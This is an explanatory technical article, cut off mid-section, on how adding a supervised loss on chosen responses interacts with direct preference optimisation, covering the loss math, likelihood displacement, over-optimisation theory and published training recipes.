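# How a supervised loss on chosen responses interferes with direct preference optimisation

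## What do the supervised loss and the DPO loss each measure?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that it took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

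Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is older and simpler than DPO, trains a model to reproduce given responses. Many recipes now combine the DPO loss with an SFT loss on the better response. Whether and when the SFT loss interferes with DPO depends on what each loss measures. Both losses start from the log-probability of a response.

### The log-probability of a response

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36.

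For longer responses the product becomes absurdly small. Two hundred tokens at 0.7 each give about 10⁻³¹. So people work with the natural logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, $y_i$ its i-th token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before that one, and π the model. The three-token response has a log-probability of about −1.02, and the 200-token response about −71. Log-probabilities are at most zero, and values nearer zero mean a more probable response. A difference of 1 between two log-probabilities means one response is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

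Every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which gives −0.34 and −0.36 for the two examples. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) builds this division into an alternative to DPO, while standard DPO uses the undivided sum.

### The supervised loss

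A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers written θ. Training computes a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better by some chosen standard, and changes the parameters in small steps to reduce it. The gradient of the loss, written with the symbol ∇, gives how fast the loss changes with each parameter. A basic training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient.

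The SFT loss on a response is minus its log-probability. Applied to the better response of a pair, which the literature calls the chosen response and writes $y_w$ (w for "winning"), it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Papers also call this the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. For the three-token response it equals 1.02, and it would reach zero only if the model gave that response a probability of one. The formula contains one model and one response. It does not include the rejected response $y_l$ (l for "losing"), which is the worse of the pair.

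The SFT term is an extra loss that stays active during DPO. People often confuse it with the SFT stage of training, which usually comes before DPO. In that stage, developers fine-tune a raw text predictor on good example responses.

### Implicit rewards and the preference margin

DPO trains on preference pairs. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for the open-source training library TRL gives a short example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real responses often run to several paragraphs, and the rejected response may be only slightly worse.

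DPO also needs two models. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is trained, while the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy that serves as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues start both from the SFT model. If they lack the SFT model that generated the dataset's responses, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference. In Hugging Face's code, the reference defaults to the policy as it was before DPO began.

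The comparison of the two models gives each response an implicit reward:

$$\text{implicit reward of } y = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \vert x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \vert x)\big]$$

The implicit reward is the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference, multiplied by a constant β. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference, and negative if less probable. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, so a response whose log-probability rises from −43 to −42 gains an implicit reward of 0.1. DPO does not train a separate reward model.

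The preference margin, m, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It is useful to write it out with the terms grouped by model:

$$m = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

So m measures how far the gap between the two responses has moved since the reference, and not how large the gap is. (Terminology varies. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, use "margin" for the policy's own gap, with no reference model in it.)

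### The DPO loss

For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 at m = 2 and about 2.13 at m = −2.

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their hidden rewards. RLHF seeks the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. For the optimal policy, a response's reward equals its implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so this term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

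So σ(m) is the modelled probability that a rater would pick the chosen response, and the DPO loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Both losses are, in a sense, negative log-likelihoods. The SFT loss measures how improbable the chosen text is under the policy, while the DPO loss measures how improbable the rater's choice is when reward is measured by the change from reference to policy.

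Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. This gives m = 0 and σ(m) = ½, so the DPO loss is ln 2, about 0.693, for every pair and every β. A first DPO loss far from 0.693 suggests that the policy and the reference do not match. The SFT loss has no universal starting value because it depends on the model and on the length and difficulty of the response.

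From there the DPO loss falls as m grows, but it never reaches zero at any finite margin. Xu and colleagues show that, as a result, in an idealised model with only two possible responses and no labelling errors, the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues, roughly with the logarithm of time.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

There are two natural ways to ask whether a policy has got a pair right. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive preference margin. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability, with no reference model involved. A single pair can pass on reward accuracy and fail on ranking accuracy:

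| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −43 | −40 | −3 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −42 | −41 | −1 |
| Implicit reward (β = 1) | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The gaps in the last column come from an example in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026); the individual log-probabilities are illustrative. The reference made the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the chosen one, and training cut that to about 2.7 times. The margin is +2, so the pair counts as correct on reward accuracy, but the policy would still produce the rejected response more often than the chosen one. Conversely, if the reference gap were +3 and the policy gap +1, the margin would be −2 and the pair would count as incorrect, even though the policy still favoured the chosen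 response.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact value to which the DPO loss must fall for the policy to rank a pair correctly. Let c be the reference's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In the table c = 3, so the threshold is about 0.049, and the loss of 0.127 is still too high. If the reference already ranks the pair correctly, any loss below ln 2 is enough, because it means that training has widened the gap in favour of the chosen response.

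This happens often. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracies below 60% for a range of preference-tuned models on common preference datasets. They also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. At its lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Yuan and colleagues report a ranking accuracy of 55.9% after DPO in one run with Llama-3-8B. Using length-normalised log-probabilities, Meng and colleagues found that the reward and likelihood orderings matched on only about half of the training pairs.

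Length normalisation visibly changes such figures. According to Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation set with plain log-probabilities and 54% with normalised ones. Chosen responses are often longer, and extra length lowers their summed log-probability. But nobody knows how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities, so the normalised figure does not describe what the model would produce.

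Even perfect training would leave some pairs misranked. At the exact optimum of the KL-constrained problem, the policy's gap equals the reference's gap plus the true difference in reward divided by β. With a reference gap of −3, a reward difference of 2 and β = 1, the optimum has a gap of −1, which is the policy in the table. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the set of policies that improve on the reference for a pair but still give the rejected response the higher probability the "undesirable solution space". They argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair correctly. But the algebra behind the DPO loss holds whatever the sign of the gap, so their condition seems better read as describing when the optimum also ranks pairs correctly.

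Most of the shortfall in ranking accuracy comes from training that stops well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect optimisation would give Zephyr-7B-DPO a ranking accuracy of 90% to 100% on AlpacaFarm, depending on β, but they observed 42%.

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because people sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference. But they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's output to a competitor's) rose together while the policy stayed near the reference. When the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. DPO users are more likely to see reward accuracy, because Hugging Face's code logs it during training, along with the average margin.

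### The combined loss and its gradient

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write the combination of the two losses as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(m) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where α, the SFT weight, is a number that the developer picks. Other papers call it λ. With α = 0 this is plain DPO.

The gradient takes two steps. First, the slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). Second, m depends on the parameters only through the policy, because the reference is frozen, so the gradient of m is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Multiplying these gives the DPO part. The SFT part is simply −α times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability. With the sign reversed, so that the expression shows the direction in which a basic training step moves the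 parameters, the total for one pair is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big[\beta\sigma(-m) + \alpha\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \beta\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The gradient of the chosen response's log-probability has the coefficient βσ(−m) + α, and the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability has the coefficient −βσ(−m). Plain DPO has no α term, so its two coefficients are equal and opposite.

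The factor σ(−m) weights each pair. It is ½ at the start of training, approaches 1 on pairs with a very negative margin, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, so DPO concentrates on the pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen log-probability and lowering the rejected one without this weight, and on a summarisation task the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

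The SFT weight does not change with the margin. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the coefficients at the start of training are 1.05 for the chosen response and −0.05 for the rejected one. At m = 2, they are about 1.01 and −0.01.

The same expression can also be arranged by loss instead of by response:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

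The part of the gradient with the square brackets is the contrastive signal, which depends on the difference between the two responses. The rest is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, scaled by α.

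## Why do people add a supervised term to DPO?

The DPO loss depends on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses only through their difference. Suppose training lowers the chosen log-probability by 5 and the rejected one by 20. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.201, yet the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response. Raising the chosen log-probability by 15 and leaving the rejected one unchanged would give the same loss.

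People add the SFT term mainly to prevent DPO from lowering the probability of chosen responses. They also add it because DPO gives the model little training in what the chosen and rejected responses have in common, such as grammar or format.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability the chosen responses lose must go to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

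Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a small example of why the DPO loss does not rule this out. Three responses, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when b has probability zero, however the rest is split between a and c, so a policy that produces c, the worst response, half the time still minimises the loss. Adding −log π(a) breaks the tie, because that term is lowest when a has probability one.

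In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) observed the same drift in a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses gained probability at first. Later they lost it, and the two unseen responses gained. The network trained on the same pairs for hundreds of epochs, while real DPO runs often make a single pass through the data, so the toy model exaggerates the effect.

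Yan and colleagues explain the drift by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative for the chosen response also approaches zero, while the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit. The two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, so the imbalance partly reflects the choice of variable. Still, only the SFT term keeps pushing the chosen response's probability up once the margin is large.

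Real language models can show displacement after training on a single pair of one-token answers. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, models had to say whether they agreed with a statement in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on the chosen answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The probability of the chosen token dropped in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

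| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

The displacement in the first row is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one answer over a near-synonym made the opposite answer more likely.

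The vectors that a language model stores for its tokens explain this effect. Razin and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of training, that the other tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align best with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" presumably share a component that stands for negation. The subtraction removes much of that component, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

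The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. For over 70% of the prompts, both were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

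Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses worked better, and raised refusal rates by more than the SFT term did.

The amount of displacement depends heavily on the data. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024 as a remedy, suspected that pairs differing in only a few tokens cause it. Razin and colleagues tested this by running DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset. When they grouped the pairs by the number of edits separating the two responses, the chosen log-probability rose in almost every group. When they grouped them by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, it fell sharply for the most similar pairs and rose for the least similar. Near-identical pairs are probably rare in chat data, so Pal and colleagues could still be right about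 pairs such as two maths solutions that differ in one number.

A fall in the chosen log-probability is also a poor sign of harm by itself. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems, using four combinations of sources for the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen log-probability fell only when both responses came from the Baichuan2 family, and then only slightly, from −0.918 to −0.968 per token in the 13-billion-parameter model. Those runs also gave the best results. The 13-billion-parameter model's share of fully correct solutions rose from 32.2% to 37.1%, while the other three combinations left it between 26.8% and 32.9%. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign and need no remedy in general instruction-following, because DPO has a good record there.

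### What the two responses share

The second motive follows from the same subtraction. Take the responses "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon". The first five words have the same log-probabilities in both, because each word has the same context. These log-probabilities cancel exactly in the margin and its gradient, leaving only the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon". If training made the opening words less probable, the DPO loss would not change.

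After the two responses diverge, the cancellation is only approximate. Both may still use full sentences and stay on topic, but with different words in different contexts. The gradients of their log-probabilities therefore share a part that pushes towards fluent, relevant text in general. The subtraction removes most of this shared part. The SFT term involves no subtraction, so it trains every token of the chosen response, including those five opening words.

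The same limitation applies to rewards. Liu and colleagues note that developers can learn only about differences in reward from preference comparisons. If every response in a dataset is grammatical, developers can't learn from the comparisons how much to reward grammar.

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, encounter this problem when training agents, models that act by calling tools or using web pages. An agent's action must be the right decision and also follow a strict format. They pair an expert's action with a wrong action sampled from the model, and discard any sample that their software cannot parse, so the pairs contain no examples of invalid formatting. They keep an SFT term partly to keep the policy close to valid syntax.

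Only features that both responses share cancel out, so if the rejected response breaks a formatting rule that the chosen one follows, DPO does train the policy to follow the rule. Chen and Yuille warn that differences in how two actions are written can even dominate the gradient, so that DPO mostly trains the wording rather than the decision. DPO also usually starts from a model that SFT has already made fluent, so the SFT term mostly has to preserve fluency, which is easier than teaching it.

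### Recipes that adopted the term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with and without the supervised term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 20 or 30 worked solutions to each problem from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired those that reached the right answer with those that did not. Then they trained on the pairs and repeated the process with the new model. They tried SFT weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and settled on 1, with β = 0.1 in the main experiment. The table shows test accuracy (%) after one round on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition maths (MATH).

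| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The combined loss did best on all three, and running SFT before DPO did not match it. How much each loss contributed varied by benchmark. On MATH, SFT alone achieved 4.3 of the combined loss's 5.2-point gain, so the contrast added little, while on ARC-Challenge plain DPO achieved 5.0 of the 7.0 points. On GSM8K, the chosen log-probability fell under plain DPO and rose with the SFT term. The gap between chosen and rejected responses kept growing in both cases, so the SFT term did not stop the contrast from working in these runs.

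One reason may be that the term was much weaker than you would expect from its weight of 1. Pang and colleagues divided the SFT loss by the length of the response, but did not do the same to the log-probabilities in the DPO loss. For a 200-token solution, the SFT term adds 1/200 = 0.005 to the coefficient of the chosen response's gradient, instead of 1. The DPO coefficient starts at 0.05 and stays above 0.005 until the margin reaches about 3.

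Pang and colleagues limit their claim to pairs that mostly come from a recent version of the model, so both responses are fairly probable from the start. They are unsure whether the term is needed for pairs from other models.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly the opposite rationale. NVIDIA wanted the term to keep the policy close to the preference data, especially because the reference model had not generated those data. During plain DPO, its engineers had seen the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses drop steadily, even when the chosen responses were good, and had seen gains on one benchmark come with losses on another. They tried SFT weights from 0.00001 to 0.001, with β between 0.0003 and 0.003. Where they lacked a known correct answer, they used a reward model to pick examples with good chosen responses, so that the policy would not learn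 to imitate poor ones.

NVIDIA reports no run without the term. Scores barely moved during this stage. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, went from 61.4% to 61.7%. In the next stage, NVIDIA replaced the DPO loss with one that matches the margin to the size of the reward difference, and kept an SFT term with a weight of 0.00001. IFEval accuracy rose to 78.2% after one round, but the dataset had also grown from 160,000 to 300,000 pairs, so the increase cannot be attributed to the small SFT weight.

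Meta also added the term when training its Llama 3 models, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and to stop the chosen responses from losing probability (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

These recipes all date from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones they produced, but the SFT term is still in use. Chen and Yuille's 2026 recipe uses an SFT weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.008, and divides β by the square root of the longer action's length. For a 100-token action, the DPO coefficient starts at 0.0004. The SFT coefficient is 0.5 if the loss sums over tokens, as in their formula, and would be 0.005 if it averaged over them, so it is larger than the DPO coefficient from the first step in both cases.

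Chen and Yuille argue that the two losses do not conflict at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference. If the rejected action is a random sample from the policy, the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero, so the rejected half of the DPO gradient disappears and leaves the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. They extend the argument to their actual rule, which picks the most probable wrong action among four samples. The proof covers only the start of training and treats the policy as a table with one adjustable score per action. It also implies that in this setting the contrast initially adds nothing that the SFT term lacks.

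Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of ready-made settings for the TRL library, includes several that combine DPO with an SFT term. The SFT weight is 1 for Pang and colleagues' method and for Mixed Preference Optimization, a late-2024 method for models that handle images, and 0.005 for Liu and colleagues' method. The settings for Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, have no SFT term and use length normalisation in the DPO loss. The term therefore remains an ordinary option, though these presets do not show how many laboratories use it.

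### The SFT term as protection against over-optimisation

Liu and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical case for the supervised term, starting from the problem of over-optimisation. A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons is unreliable on responses unlike those in the data, so a policy that maximises its reward tends to drift towards responses whose rewards the model overestimates. DPO's implicit reward has the same weakness.

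Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward function:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a) - r(x,a_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

Here a is a response from the policy, and a₀ is a response from some baseline, such as the chosen responses in the dataset. 𝓛(r) measures how badly the reward function r fits the comparisons, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The inner minimisation favours a reward function that fits the data reasonably well but scores the policy no higher than the baseline. The policy therefore gains little from responses whose high reward isn't supported by the data.

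This becomes DPO with an SFT term in three steps:

1. Under certain conditions, the minimisation and the maximisation can swap places.
2. For any fixed r, the best policy has a known formula, the same one that underlies DPO. It allows r to be rewritten in terms of the policy, which turns 𝓛(r) into the DPO loss.
3. In the remaining terms, the normalising constants cancel. Apart from a constant, what is left is −ηβ log π(a₀|x), averaged over the baseline responses.

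If the baseline consists of the chosen responses, this last expression is the SFT loss with weight α = ηβ.

Liu and colleagues then bound the difference in average true reward between the resulting policy and any competing policy that the data cover. With N comparisons, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that:

- raters follow the Bradley-Terry model;
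- the true reward is bounded and belongs to the family of reward functions under consideration;
- this family is regular enough for the swap in the first step;
- the dataset contains enough information about the kinds of responses that the competing policy gives;
- training finds the exact optimum.

The bound's constants are so large that, if rewards range from 0 to 5, it exceeds 5, the largest difference possible, until the dataset holds millions of comparisons. So the result is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size in a real run.

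The bound also concerns the average true reward of the policy's responses, not the preference margin. A policy can satisfy it and still have a smaller margin than plain DPO would reach, on some or all pairs. Liu and colleagues stress that β only rescales the DPO gradient for each pair, while the SFT term changes its direction. That change in direction protects against over-optimisation, but it also makes it possible for the SFT term to interfere with the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

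Nor does the theorem support a large SFT weight. It sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N, so their product α shrinks roughly as 1/N. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005. An SFT weight of 1 with β = 0.1 corresponds to η = 10, which is 2,000 times as much, unless the SFT loss is divided by length. (Hugging Face's preset treats 0.005 as the whole SFT weight, although in the formula it still has to be multiplied by β.)

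Those experiments used two 7-billion-parameter set-ups based on the Zephyr chat models. With the SFT term, the chosen responses kept a notably higher log-probability than under plain DPO. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model trained with the SFT term by 56% to 44% in one set-up and by 54% to 46% in the other. With 150 examples in each comparison, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is convincing alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a larger test also judged by GPT-4, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% in the first set-up and from 15.4% to 15.5% in the second.

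## Why does the supervised term ignore the rejected response?

The SFT loss does not depend on the rejected response, which does not appear in its formula. In the table's example, the reference model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −40, and β = 0.1. The table compares three policies that also give the chosen response −40 but differ on the rejected one.

| Log-probability of the rejected response | SFT loss | Preference margin | DPO loss |
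|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 40 | +2 | 0.13 |
| −40 | 40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| −30 | 40 | −1 | 1.31 |

In the last row, the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, yet the SFT loss is the same as in the first row. Replacing every rejected response in a dataset with random text would not change the SFT gradient.

### The target of the SFT term

Let q(y) be the share of a prompt's comparisons in which raters chose response y. The SFT loss, averaged over those comparisons, splits into two parts:

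$$\text{average SFT loss} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy of q, measures how varied the chosen responses are, and training cannot change it. The second part is zero only when the policy equals q. So the SFT term trains the policy to reproduce the distribution of chosen responses. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) prove this for a wider family of methods that raise the likelihood of some responses without directly lowering any. They say such methods lack a "negative gradient".

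This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. It averages over the chosen responses instead of the policy's own, so it becomes large when the policy gives very little probability to a response that raters sometimes chose. A policy that always writes the most popular response therefore has a high SFT loss, unless raters always choose that response.

Rejected responses do influence q indirectly, since a response has to beat something to be chosen. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, work out the effect for pairs sampled independently from one model:

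$$q(y) \propto p(y) \times \big(\text{average probability that } y \text{ beats another sample}\big)$$

p is the model that wrote the responses. The average winning probability over all samples is one half, so even a response that wins every time is only twice as likely under q as under p. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that the win rate of q against p is 50% plus twice the variance of the winning probabilities. If raters agreed on a strict ranking of a very large number of responses, this win rate would be two thirds. DPO's target has no such limit, because its win rate can approach the maximum as β gets smaller.

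The SFT term has a less ambitious target than DPO, but training reaches it more reliably. When Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of ranked chat responses, SFT achieved about the win rate that the formula predicted, while DPO fell short of its prediction when β was small.

The SFT target also omits the reference model. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives SFT from a general imitation objective that includes a KL penalty towards the reference, but by the end of the derivation the reference's log-probability is a constant with no gradient. The SFT term can therefore move the policy away from the reference in either direction, including the one that reduces the preference margin.

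### How a rejected response loses probability

The SFT term can still lower a rejected response's probability, because probabilities sum to one. A simple example is a model whose only parameters are a separate score for each complete response. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model starts with four equally likely responses, of which one is chosen, one is rejected and two do not appear in the dataset. The table compares one large SFT step with a DPO step that widens the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by the same amount.

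| | Chosen | Rejected | Each absent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After the SFT step | 47.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| After the DPO step | 38.7% | 14.3% | 23.5% |

Under SFT, the rejected response loses exactly as much probability as two responses that no rater has seen. According to a formula that Tajwar and colleagues derive for such a model, one SFT step changes each response's log-probability by the learning rate times (target probability − current probability), plus a constant that is the same for every response. The rejected and unseen responses all have a target of zero, so their log-probabilities change equally if they start with the same probability.

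The rejected response can even become more likely. If one absent response starts at 90% and the chosen and rejected responses at 5% each, the same SFT step raises the rejected response to 8.8%, because the absent response loses so much probability that both of the others gain some. The chosen response rises further, to 23.8%, so the gap between chosen and rejected still widens. The matching DPO step would lower the rejected response to 3.0%.

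Xu and colleagues compare the speed of the two losses in Theorem 2.2 of their paper. There are only two responses, and $\pi_l$ is the policy's probability for the rejected one. With learning rate η, it changes at these rates:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \frac{d\pi_l}{dt} = -2\eta\,\pi_l^2\,(1-\pi_l)$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \frac{d\pi_l}{dt} = -2\eta\,\beta\sigma(-m)\,\pi_l\,(1-\pi_l)$$

Both rates contain one factor of $\pi_l$ from the softmax. The SFT rate contains a second because the SFT gradient on each score is proportional to one minus the chosen response's probability, which equals $\pi_l$ when there are only two responses. As the rejected response becomes rare, the SFT rate therefore shrinks in proportion to $\pi_l^2$, while the DPO rate stays roughly proportional to $\pi_l$.

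The theorem assumes that:

- there are only two possible responses, and the same one always wins;
- each response has its own score, with no shared parameters;
- training takes infinitely small steps, each using the whole dataset;
- for the DPO part, $\pi_l$ stays above some fixed positive level.

The last condition is necessary because σ(−m) also shrinks as the margin grows. With a 50/50 reference, DPO's pressure eventually falls in proportion to $\pi_l^{1+\beta}$. This is nearly linear in $\pi_l$ when β = 0.1 but quadratic when β = 1, where the two losses are identical in this setting. So the separation in the theorem depends on a small β.

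A small β also makes DPO slow at first. With β = 0.1 and the chosen and rejected responses starting at 50% each, SFT initially lowers the rejected response's probability ten times as fast as DPO does. The two speeds are equal when that probability reaches about 4%, and at 0.1% DPO is about 33 times as fast. These numbers are most relevant to the token at which two real responses diverge, such as "Paris" or "Lyon", because both options can have sizeable probabilities there. A complete 200-token response starts with a probability so small that its square is negligible.

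Experiments with real models are consistent with this account. Xu and colleagues multiplied the rejected response's part of the DPO loss by a factor γ and trained on maths problems. With γ = 0, which removes the rejected response from the loss, accuracy levelled off at 66%. With γ = 0.25, which applies a weak direct penalty to the rejected response, accuracy reached about 99% on held-out data.

Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses, using Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. Under SFT, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities stayed near zero. It grew under DPO, which also produced responses with higher rewards. But the two methods did equally well in a synthetic task where the best response length was already the most common one. The lack of a penalty on rejected responses matters most when training has to move the policy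 far from where it started.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 models trained on pairs of preference tasks, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, SFT on one task interfered with the other task 11 to 35 times as much as DPO did. The paper attributes the difference partly to the cancellation in the DPO gradient, which SFT lacks because it leaves out the rejected response.

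### When raters disagree

In Theorem 2.2 the same response always wins, but real raters often disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of 37% for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, although much of that disagreement may be random noise.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, with no shared parameters. A is chosen over B in 60% of comparisons. The reference gives each response a probability of 50%, and β = 0.1. B is chosen in the other 40% of comparisons, and there the SFT term trains the policy to write B.

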